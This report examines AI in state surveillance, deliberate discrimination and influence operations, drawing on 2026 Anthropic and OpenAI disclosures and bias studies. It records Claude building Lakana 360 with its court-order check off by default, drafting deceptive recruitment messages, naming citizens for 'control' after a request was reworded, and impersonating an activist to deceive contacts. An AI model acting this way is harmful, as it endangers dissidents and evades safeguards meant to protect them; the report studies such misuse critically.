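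Data brokers supply many of the records, which they gather from apps, shops and advertisers. Khlaaf and colleagues note that personal data from brokers also ends up in the training data of commercial models, and that the data a company gathers to target advertisements can equally serve as military intelligence. Breaches supply records that no broker could lawfully sell. Old leaks remain useful, and the activist who attacked European parties combined old leaks with newly stolen files.

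Governments can buy data from brokers as well as steal it. In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden released a letter in which the US National Security Agency confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet use from companies. An agency can buy information that it would otherwise need a court's permission to demand.

Removing names from a file before selling it offers limited protection, because the risk of re-identification depends on what other data the buyer holds. Even if a broker checks the file against every other database on the market, data that leaks later could identify people in it.

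## What has general-purpose AI changed about surveillance?

Records are of little use until somebody makes sense of them, and that used to take a great many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. Few governments could afford that. General-purpose AI lets a government do similar work with far fewer people, though it helps more at some stages than at others:

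| Stage | What it involves | What used to limit it | What AI can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathering messages, call records, posts and images | Access and engineers | Write the collection software |
| Link | Joining records about the same person or group | Slow comparison of mismatched files | Write code to join databases, and compare free text |
| Identify | Putting a name to an account, voice or phone | Investigators' time | Weigh scattered clues, and build identification tools |
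| Interpret | Judging what people mean, believe or plan | Analysts who knew the language | Translate, summarise and score in bulk |
| Act | Questioning, recruiting, threatening or arresting people | Officers and informants | Draft messages and suggest targets |

Computers long ago took over much of the work of collecting surveillance data, such as records of phone calls, but interpreting the data was harder to automate. A keyword search for "march" returns messages about protests, military bands and the month, and it misses a group that calls its protest a picnic. A language model can look for people who are planning a protest, whatever words they use.

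An agency that wanted its own monitoring system used to need a team of engineers or a contract with a surveillance company. Now one person who knows what the agency wants can have a coding agent write much of the software.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes both uses in operations that the company stopped between January and July. The evidence comes mainly from the operators' activity on Claude, so it shows a lot about what they asked the model to do but much less about what happened to the people they were watching.

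### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

In Mali, where a military junta governs, a single Claude subscriber used Claude Code to build a national surveillance system called Lakana 360, according to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026). Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, who worked with the state intelligence service.

Lakana 360 covers the country's three mobile operators, which together have roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a voice after the speaker changes SIM cards, infer secret meetings, and pick out people who use encryption or a VPN, a service that hides internet traffic from the phone company. It also matches people against the national biometric register. A language model then writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

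Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The consultant asked for a dossier tool without that requirement, so its court-order check is off by default. The tool also keeps data indefinitely.

The consultant decided what the system should do, and Claude did most of the engineering. Anthropic's report is not entirely consistent about Claude's role in the dossiers. One passage says the consultant directed Claude to generate them, but another says Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. The second account fits the finished system better, since that system runs entirely on local models.

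Anthropic could not switch Lakana 360 off because the software and the model that writes the dossiers both run on computers in Mali, so no request reaches Anthropic when an officer looks up a number. Its ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to repair or extend the system, but another coding agent could do that work. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that other operators had also moved to open models when Claude's safeguards hindered them.

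Anthropic reports that its user deployed the platform, but it does not identify anyone officers have tracked with it or say how accurate the voice recognition is. The potential harm is still serious, because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented cases of Malian security services detaining or abducting opposition figures and journalists.

### The search for Uyghurs in Syria

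The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. Some have fought in Syria and recently joined the country's new army, in units that the Chinese government considers terrorist. A Chinese-speaking operator used Claude to look for people who might have access to those units and could be persuaded to report on them.

Software unconnected to Claude copied conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned the conversations into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and mapped their contacts. It also profiled people who might be easier to recruit because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned.

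The operator then spent several days trying to recruit people, sometimes with offers of payment. The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes this as coaching. Claude refused several other requests, including covert interrogation and the large-scale creation of fake personas.

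Claude therefore did much of the linking, identifying and interpreting, but none of the collecting and only part of the recruitment. The operator still chose whom to pursue and approached them. Anthropic suspects that the results were meant for a case officer, but does not report that anyone agreed to inform. The operator also planned to flood platforms with complaints about exiled Uyghur journalists, but Anthropic does not report that this happened.

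Anthropic is confident that the operation served the Chinese government's interests. It also thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor rather than part of a state agency. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, which points to official involvement because only someone working with China's domestic security services could put pressure on those relatives.

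Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, describe threats against relatives in China as a specific feature of the Chinese government's overseas monitoring. CIVICUS Lens cites an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which interviewed 105 Chinese exiles targeted by the state. Half said the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad.

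### Iran's shared case files

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. The units shared no staff or code, but both fed information into a central system called Arman. A person's file in Arman has a tab marked "action" and lists their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

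One unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write surveillance tools. Its main product was a Firefox browser extension that appeared to show prayer times but collected people's identities from social networks. The unit finished the extension, and a member used it to gather identities in bulk. Other tools linked phone numbers and messaging accounts to names.

The other unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. The unit gave Claude Arman's source code and had it build a web interface, so Arman evidently existed before Claude worked on it. The unit also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though an agency may exaggerate its output to impress superiors. Anthropic does not report what happened to the owners of the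 39 accounts or what officers entered under "action".

Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it accepted many requests to write surveillance software, which can look like ordinary programming. In a separate Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

### Surveillance as office work

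Several of the Chinese cases Anthropic reported involve routine paperwork. One operator used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The templates for these files had a space for each person's exploitable weaknesses. According to Anthropic, this work had once required many teams of analysts, and a single office now produced thousands of investigations a month.

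A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on activists abroad, and turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. It also asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another operator, probably a government contractor, automated a daily review of 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles. One analyst could read that many, so automating the review saved fairly little work.

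Claude's safeguards were inconsistent here too. Claude refused a police academy student's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After the student reworded the request, Claude named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another case, Claude complied throughout many sessions.

Klein told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. Anthropic's cases mostly support this, since the targets came from communities that these governments have watched for years. But lower costs could let an agency watch more people within those communities. The religious affairs operator profiled a college instructor as well as cardinals, and a team with limited time would probably have started with the cardinals.

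In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a tool meant to scan social media for calls to protest against China in Western countries. The operators claimed to send their findings to Chinese authorities, and the tool appeared to run on other models, including Meta's Llama. In October 2025, OpenAI described a user who wanted help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records, though this does not show that anyone built the system.

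A larger case followed in February 2026. A user connected with a Chinese agency had uploaded internal reports about a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. CyberScoop reports that the campaign involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese AI models. Its methods included forging documents, filing false complaints about dissidents' accounts and impersonating US officials. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) adds that the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister.

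OpenAI found only one ChatGPT account involved, so it would have known almost nothing about the campaign if the user had not uploaded the reports. The campaign had hundreds of staff, which suggests that AI had not replaced most of the labour. An agency may prefer to keep its employees and use AI to help them do more.

### What the Citizen Lab researchers ask for

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has studied digital threats to activists and journalists for 25 years. Three of its researchers analysed Anthropic's cases in October for the online journal Just Security. Their article, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), is about digital transnational repression, in which governments use technology to intimidate and silence critics who live abroad.

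The researchers find that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that surveillance used to require. Exiled communities leave many traces on social media, in messaging groups and on their organisations' websites, and a model can combine these into profiles of people's contacts, politics and whereabouts. A few employees can then supervise a system that repeats the process every day. The profiles could help an agency follow people, coerce them or recruit informants, but the researchers note that Anthropic did not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

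Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat and to look for combinations of activity instead of obvious keywords. For example, one customer might monitor social media, locate people, infer their politics and profile their weaknesses. A marketing firm might do the first three, but it would have less reason to do all four. This approach would suit the Uyghur case well. It would be less useful in Mali, where most of the work was software engineering, and against operators who spread their requests over many accounts.

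Pundyk and colleagues also ask companies to publish comparable reports and warn the communities that operators target. Google and Apple already notify users whom they believe state hackers have attacked. This is harder for an AI company, because the targets may never have used its product and it may have no way to contact them. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages they understand. A warning would have to be fairly specific to help, since their earlier interviews found that these threats already lead exiles to censor themselves and withdraw from activism.

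Finally, they want companies to preserve detailed records, including evidence of who was responsible, for future lawsuits and criminal investigations. They acknowledge that the law on what to keep varies by country and is contested. The records would also contain personal information that governments had compiled about the victims, so companies would need to protect the records from those governments. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI as of 8 November.

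### An accurate detector that is usually wrong

When an agency screens a whole population, even an accurate system can mostly flag the wrong people. Here is an invented example, which does not describe Lakana 360. A country has 25 million people, and its security service is looking for 5,000 of them. Its detector finds 99 per cent of these targets and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of everyone else:

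- Targets flagged: 5,000 × 0.99 = 4,950
- Other people flagged: 24,995,000 × 0.005 = 124,975
- Share of flagged people who are targets: 4,950 ÷ 129,925 ≈ 3.8 per cent

The detector flags about 130,000 people, and more than 96 per cent of them are not targets. Non-targets outnumber targets by about 5,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one non-target in 5,000.

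A careful agency would check the 130,000 files before acting. At half an hour each, this would take one analyst 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. A language model could read them much faster, but it might not correct the detector's mistakes. If a journalist often phones dissidents, the detector may flag the journalist as one of them, and a model that reads the same call records may make the same mistake.

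A repressive government may not mind these errors. It can question 130,000 people without justifying itself to a court, and most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly suspects. If it wants to discourage dissent, frightening innocent people may even help, because nobody can be sure of staying off the list. The agency also decides who counts as a target, so it can later decide that someone it wrongly flagged was a suspect.

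### When the state acts within the law

Democracies also have reasons to analyse large amounts of private data. In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals. Europol later said that investigators had intercepted more than 115 million conversations and that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests. One person spending ten seconds on each conversation would need more than 170 years of full-time work to read them all, so software that finds a planned murder among them in time could save a life.

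Supporters of AI in policing and counter-terrorism add that a machine can protect privacy. If it scans a million messages and flags ten for an officer, the officer sees much less of other people's lives than a team of human readers would. Even without modern AI, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, David Anderson, concluded in 2016 that there was a proven operational case for intercepting communications in bulk.

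Critics reply that collecting data is different when a machine can read all of it. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for weeks took a large team, so police did it only in important cases. Similarly, a law that lets an agency keep millions of messages may have seemed acceptable because nobody could read most of them. AI removes that limit without any change in the law, both for those messages and for the records that agencies buy from data brokers.

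The two sides disagree partly about when the intrusion happens. If it happens only when an officer reads a message, AI may reduce it. But when a model infers something nobody wrote down, such as a person's religion, the agency holds a new fact about that person even if no officer has looked at it. People who know the state can analyse everything they write may also become more cautious, whether or not anyone reads it.

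In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception can be lawful, but that the interference with privacy increases as an agency moves from collecting messages to selecting and examining them. It required safeguards throughout, including independent approval at the start. If an agency uses a language model to examine every message and select a few, examination comes before selection, so safeguards that apply mainly when an analyst opens a message would come too late.

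The evidence that mass analysis prevents terrorism is also mixed. In 2014, a US government oversight board reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Better software might have found more in those records, but supporters of mass analysis would have to show that, and the same software would also reveal more about people with no link to terrorism.

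The case for using AI is stronger when police already have good reason to suspect the people whose data they hold than when they search a whole population, where nearly everyone is innocent. French police believed that most EncroChat users were criminals, so a much smaller share of flags would be wrong than in a search of 25 million people. Domestic mass surveillance was one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

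A legal limit also has to be built into the software for officers to encounter it. Mali already required a court order, but one consultant was able to leave that requirement out of the software.

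## How is AI used to discriminate on purpose?

Software that watches a whole population, ranks job applicants or checks benefit claims can be stricter with one group than with others. Sometimes the owner intends this. In other cases the owner discovers the bias and keeps using the software, perhaps because fixing it would be expensive. The bias can also be unintended, as with the recruitment tool that learned from years of hiring men.

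US constitutional law distinguishes between tolerating a bias and wanting it. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts rule that favoured military veterans for public jobs, although legislators must have known that nearly all veterans were men. The court held that discrimination is intentional only if lawmakers act "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. By that test, only an owner who wants the bias is clearly misusing AI, though a known bias looks less like an oversight the longer the owner tolerates it.

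### How a motive hides in ordinary choices

Someone who builds a hiring model has to choose what it should predict, which past examples it should learn from and which facts about applicants it should use. Any of these choices can introduce bias by accident. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) points out that a prejudiced person can make the same choices deliberately, which the paper calls masking. An employer who prefers not to hire mothers could have a model predict unbroken years of employment, and defend this as a measure of reliability. Outsiders usually see only the results, which can be the same whichever choice introduced the bias and whether or not it was deliberate.

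Masking often relies on a proxy, a fact that stands in for another. If nine in ten residents of a postcode belong to an ethnic minority, a lender that refuses everyone there will refuse mostly minority applicants, even if its files never mention ethnicity. Deleting the ethnicity column is therefore a weak protection, because a model can often infer ethnicity from addresses, schools and shopping habits.

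However, using a proxy does not prove that a firm meant to discriminate. The law article *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* uses the term "proxy discrimination" only for a neutral-looking practice that is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it disadvantages a group. A firm can meet that definition without knowing it. If belonging to a group predicts something the firm wants, a model will use stand-ins for the group, and the firm will notice only that its results are good.

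Barocas and Selbst thought that discrimination by such models was almost always unintended. If so, an investigator who finds a biased model will suspect an accident first, which helps anyone who discriminated on purpose. Incident records can also hide deliberate discrimination. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* files proxy discrimination under bias, not misuse, so a masked case would probably be misfiled. It might also go unrecorded. The paper calls bias common, but only nine of its 133 incidents fall under bias and five other categories combined, and its author suspects that organisations rarely disclose such failures.

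### From instructions to labels

At the system level, an employer who uses a chatbot to rank applications can tell it to put certain surnames last. As with the changes to Grok's instructions, one edit affects everyone the system deals with. A court could read that instruction, so a careful employer would use a proxy instead, such as a preference for applicants with a short commute.

Fine-tuning a model on hostile material leaves no written instruction to discriminate. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's notoriously racist politics board and had bots post its output there. He did it as a stunt, and the model wasn't used to make decisions about anyone. A model that openly insults people would also be a poor tool for hiding deliberate discrimination, whereas training on thousands of slightly unfair assessments would be harder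 to notice.

A model can learn prejudice from data that contains no hostile text, because it learns from labels, the answers attached to its training examples. In about 1980, St George's Hospital Medical School in London began using a program that imitated its staff's earlier decisions about which applicants to interview. The staff had favoured men and people with European names, so the program did too. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988. The school had apparently wanted consistency, but someone who wants to discriminate can deliberately use decisions they know were prejudiced as labels.

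At the algorithm level, a developer can design software to predict people's ethnicity. This is the best-documented form of deliberate discrimination using AI, and most of the evidence comes from China.

### Uyghur recognition in Chinese cameras

Face recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with stored photographs, while Uyghur recognition estimates whether a stranger is Uyghur. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) told an unofficial tribunal in London that Uyghur recognition is not a by-product of face recognition. Developers need a separate collection of thousands of Uyghur faces, and labelling it probably takes thousands of hours. This work has to be deliberate, so the feature is much better evidence of intentional discrimination than error rates that differ between groups.

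In 2017 IPVM, a US organisation that investigates the surveillance industry, found a draft standard in which China's Ministry of Public Security asked for cameras to distinguish Uyghur from non-Uyghur faces. The ministry never published the draft, but a similar standard from the same year called for "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming a group. Public tenders in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, all outside Xinjiang, did name Uyghurs.

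The best-known document is a Huawei test report from January 2018. Huawei tested face-recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, on its own equipment and recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed. The report was marked confidential, but Huawei had put it on its public website, according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*. Android Central's *Huawei reportedly tested a facial recognition system that targeted Uighur minorities* reports that when the story broke in December 2020, Huawei called this "simply a test" with no real-world application and said it did not provide custom algorithms. Megvii said its technology was not designed to target ethnic groups, according to ID Tech Wire.

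Huawei may be right about deployment, since the report does not show that police ever received an alarm from this combination. Megvii's reply is harder to accept, because the report lists the alarm among the basic functions of Megvii's software, and in 2019 the company applied for a patent on a system that sorts faces into classes including Han, China's majority group, and Uyghur. Huawei had filed a similar application with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2018.

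IPVM also found the feature at other large companies. A customer guide for Alibaba's cloud service listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the questions the software could answer, apparently for screening pictures and videos online. Alibaba said it had tried the feature only in a test environment and had removed ethnic tags. Dahua, the second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, described "real-time Uyghur warnings" for police in a 2019 company document. It also deleted a software kit from its website after the kit's Uyghur category became public.

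Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance cameras, advertised a camera in 2019 that could identify Uyghurs. It also advertised jobs labelling images and videos at a research institute in a police camp in Xinjiang's capital, and accepted only Han applicants. When IPVM asked about the advertisements, Hikvision deleted them, said the jobs were for commercial work and denied that the institute existed. It is unclear which software the labels were for. Healy notes that Hikvision finances and operates surveillance systems itself under several contracts in Xinjiang, in one county until 2040, although the company has said that it neither controls nor knows how its technology is used there.

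Chinese police have continued to buy this kind of equipment. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the US research group C4ADS, used government purchasing records to find that police in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment despite US sanctions. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, quote the term "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm" from the records. Such an alarm would cover every minority in China. The more than 340,000 records run from 2013 to January 2026, and the term's date is not given, so it does not prove that anyone was still ordering such alarms in 2025. The records also do not cover how well a product works or how police use it.

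Each of these products does a single job, but anyone can now ask a general-purpose model that accepts pictures to guess a person's ethnicity, without collecting or labelling any faces. The guess may be wrong, and commercial models often refuse to make it, but someone who has a model's weights can remove the refusal. Using a general-purpose model would also avoid creating most of the patents, tenders and job advertisements that allowed IPVM to show what these companies were doing.

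### Few proven cases elsewhere

Outside China, proven cases of deliberate discrimination using AI are rare, and the clearest ones involve fairly simple software. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its application system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the case, which covered more than 200 applicants.

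Governments have sometimes used nationality openly. Britain's Home Office dropped a tool in 2020 that rated visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners took the department to court. The Dutch tax authority used nationality to help select childcare benefit claims for checks, and the country's privacy regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021. In both cases officials chose nationality deliberately, but as a sign of risk, so the cases fall somewhere between tolerating bias and setting out to discriminate.

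In a more recent example from policing, a UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities were using drones, and face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, to enforce the compulsory headscarf. The intent to discriminate is clear because the rule itself singles out women.

### Judged by dialect

People who want to discriminate may not have to build anything if an ordinary model already has a prejudice they can use. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for such a prejudice. They showed the models tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and tweets in standard American English, then asked about the writers without mentioning race. In one part of the study, each pair of tweets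 had the same meaning.

The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with jobs such as cook and guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1 per cent of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of those who wrote in the dialect and 22.8 per cent of the others. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

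When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described them only favourably. Training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people approve of, had improved what models wrote about race without changing how they judged the dialect.

No court would decide a case on one tweet, and ten of the 12 versions were already outdated in 2024. But newer models show the same pattern. In early 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. One experiment changed only the person's name, and the other changed only the dialect. The average differences in how often the models answered yes to whether a person was hireable point in opposite directions:

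| What changed | Difference in "hireable" answers | Models showing it |
|---|---|---|
| A white name became a Black name | 3 percentage points more | 19 of 19 |
| Standard English became African American English | 31 percentage points fewer | 19 of 19 |

The gap for professional tone was even larger, at 77 points, though some of that may reflect a convention about formal writing rather than a view of the writer. The hireability gap is more worrying because it could keep someone from getting a job, but it may overstate what happens in practice. Törnberg wrote the dialect texts by systematically applying a list of grammatical features, and few applicants would use so many in a cover letter. Hofmann and colleagues found that denser use of such features produced stronger stereotypes.

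Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors look for. Swapping names on a CV is a well-known test, and the models now overcorrect for it. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that the models slightly favour Black applicants.

The way an employer uses a model can also affect its bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three older models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects generally grew when one prompt contained both tweets, as it might when an employer uses a model to rank candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap grew by about half on average. The researchers then trained a Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same score, which narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

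*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias outside American English. The study asked ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, to make recommendations for two writers, one of whom used dialect. In one task, the models chose which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. They tended to match the dialect writer with the job that requires less education. Telling the models explicitly that someone wrote in dialect made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models gave favourable answers when asked explicitly about race. Developers have probably trained their models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

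### What a hidden bias offers

An employer who wanted fewer Black staff could ask applicants for an informal personal statement and have an off-the-shelf model rank the statements. The instructions would not mention race, and the system might pass if a regulator tested it with Black and white names. If someone found that the model ranked statements in African American English lower, the employer could blame the model's developer.

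This method would be crude, though, because many Black applicants write in standard English and would not be marked down, while some white applicants would be. Filtering by postcode could well exclude more of the people the employer wants to avoid. But a hidden bias has the advantage of requiring little action from the employer, which leaves an investigator with little evidence to find.

### The same accuracy, four times the false alarms

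Here is another invented example. Police use a system to look for smugglers in two groups of 1,000 travellers. Each group contains 20 smugglers, or 2 per cent, and the system finds 18 of them. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent people in group A and 8 per cent in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people | 980 | 980 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 20 | about 78 |
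| Smugglers flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 81% |
| Correct results out of 1,000 | 978 | 920 |

The supplier can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.9 per cent, because 1,898 of the 2,000 results are correct. But a system that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the innocent people in each group, producing 49 false alarms in each, would also be 94.9 per cent accurate, so nobody could distinguish the two systems by their overall accuracy. The figure is also poor evidence that the system works, because a system that never flagged anybody would be right 98 per cent of the time.

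The damage can also grow if police record every flag as a suspicion and train the next version on those records. Group B would then appear in them 96 times and group A 38 times, although both groups smuggle equally often.

The figures show that group B is treated worse, but not why. The developer may have had too few good examples from group B. The supplier may have found the gap during testing and sold the system anyway. Or a police chief may have lowered the score needed to flag someone from group B.

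### Proving that it was deliberate

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs to know who made each choice and what they knew at the time. The best evidence is earlier versions of the instructions, changes to the flagging threshold, test results and internal messages. In the smuggling example, a record of someone lowering the threshold for group B alone would be nearly conclusive evidence of intent. A test report that managers read and ignored would prove only that they tolerated the bias. This distinction affected Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday over its applicant-screening tools. In July 2024, a US judge let the case proceed on the tools' effects but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

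Software is in one way easier to investigate than a human decision-maker, because an investigator can run the same case again with one detail changed. According to the commission's complaint, iTutorGroup rejected an applicant, then offered the same person an interview after they resubmitted the application with a later date of birth. An auditor can repeat this test thousands of times if the owner has kept the version of the software that made the decisions and will hand it over. Asking a language model to explain its decision is much less useful because, as Törnberg notes, models' explanations rarely mention such biases.

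An auditor can test a suspected proxy by removing it from the model. If a lender's model predicts repayment just as well without postcodes but refuses far fewer minority applicants, the lender has no business reason to use postcodes. This does not prove that the lender meant to discriminate, because it may never have tested the model without them. Continuing to use postcodes after seeing the result would be stronger evidence of intent. If the predictions get worse without postcodes, the lender has a defence, but it may still have chosen them partly to exclude minority applicants.

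Audits are better at measuring differences than explaining them, and they detect only the differences they test for. An auditor who varies only names will miss discrimination based on dialect, and one without records of people's ethnicity may be unable to compare ethnic groups.

Many countries prohibit some practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage, whatever the motive, and the EU bans certain kinds of biometric sorting outright. US employment law also covers unintended discrimination, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. People can still bring their own lawsuits, but they seldom have access to the system's instructions, thresholds and test results that would show what happened.

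## How well does AI-made misinformation spread and persuade?

To cause harm, false content has to reach people, and usually some of them have to believe it, whereas a surveillance system or a biased hiring tool can harm people who never learn that it exists.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the people who share it know that. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what an audience believes or does.

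An influence operation can use accurate information. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. The posts linked to legitimate news stories, and many Americans sincerely hold the same view. The operators deceived readers mainly by posing as Americans, so a fact-checker would have had little to correct.

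### What AI makes cheaper

Suppose a ferry company hires a firm to turn a town against a proposed bridge. The firm needs articles and comments about the bridge (content), apparent authors for them (personas) and a way to get the material to residents (distribution). It also needs to find out which arguments work and change the ones that don't (adaptation).

AI has cut the cost of producing content more than the other costs of a misinformation campaign. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Some were original, while others rewrote real journalists' stories with a political slant. The agency sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Its targets included the United States, Brazil, France and the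 Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found no consistent ideology and concluded that the agency probably worked for whoever paid.

AI has also made fake personas easier to create. LKM's sites used made-up reporters, and more than 250 fake X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the sites' articles. A model can even keep up a persona in conversation. People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude imitate a real activist's writing, based on about 8,400 Telegram posts. Claude then discussed politics with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI.

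AI helps much less with distributing misinformation than with producing it, as OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said in 2024, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. A model can produce more text and better translations, but the operator still needs a credible way to reach people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that comes close to a natural experiment. An operator linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six X accounts each published one. The most successful post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful received 57 on an account with 827. Differences in wording may have mattered a little, but the number of followers is a much more likely explanation for the difference in views.

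An operator can use a model to rewrite a message in minutes, but needs real readers to learn how to adapt it. An Istanbul company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Such figures might impress a client, but an operator can't learn from them which arguments persuade Malaysians.

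### How far the operations reached

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining OpenAI. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation usually uses several platforms but reaches no real audience beyond its own accounts. In Category Four, mainstream media carry the content, and in Category Five, prominent people pass it on. Category Six operations provoke a policy response or a call for violence.

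None of the five cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published in 2024, scored higher than two. Cases from the 2026 reports vary more:

| Operation | What it produced | Reach that investigators found | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | No real audience | 1 | Anthropic |
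| Chinese campaign on US technology and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 | OpenAI |
| LKM Company, France | 8,913 articles | Little engagement from real readers | 2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | Fake accounts, a fake news site and false dossiers | No sign of a real audience | 2 | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Matching videos on several channels, but no wider audience | 3 | Anthropic |
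| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio and social media content | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic |
| Russian campaign in sub-Saharan Africa | Articles by an invented academic | 53 articles online; about 3,000 followers on its largest known Facebook page | 4 | OpenAI |

The scale measures where content travelled, not how many people read or believed it. The Bangladeshi operation scored three, although Anthropic found no audience beyond the channels that carried its videos. The articles in Africa scored four because news sites published them, and would have scored the same even if hardly anyone had read them.

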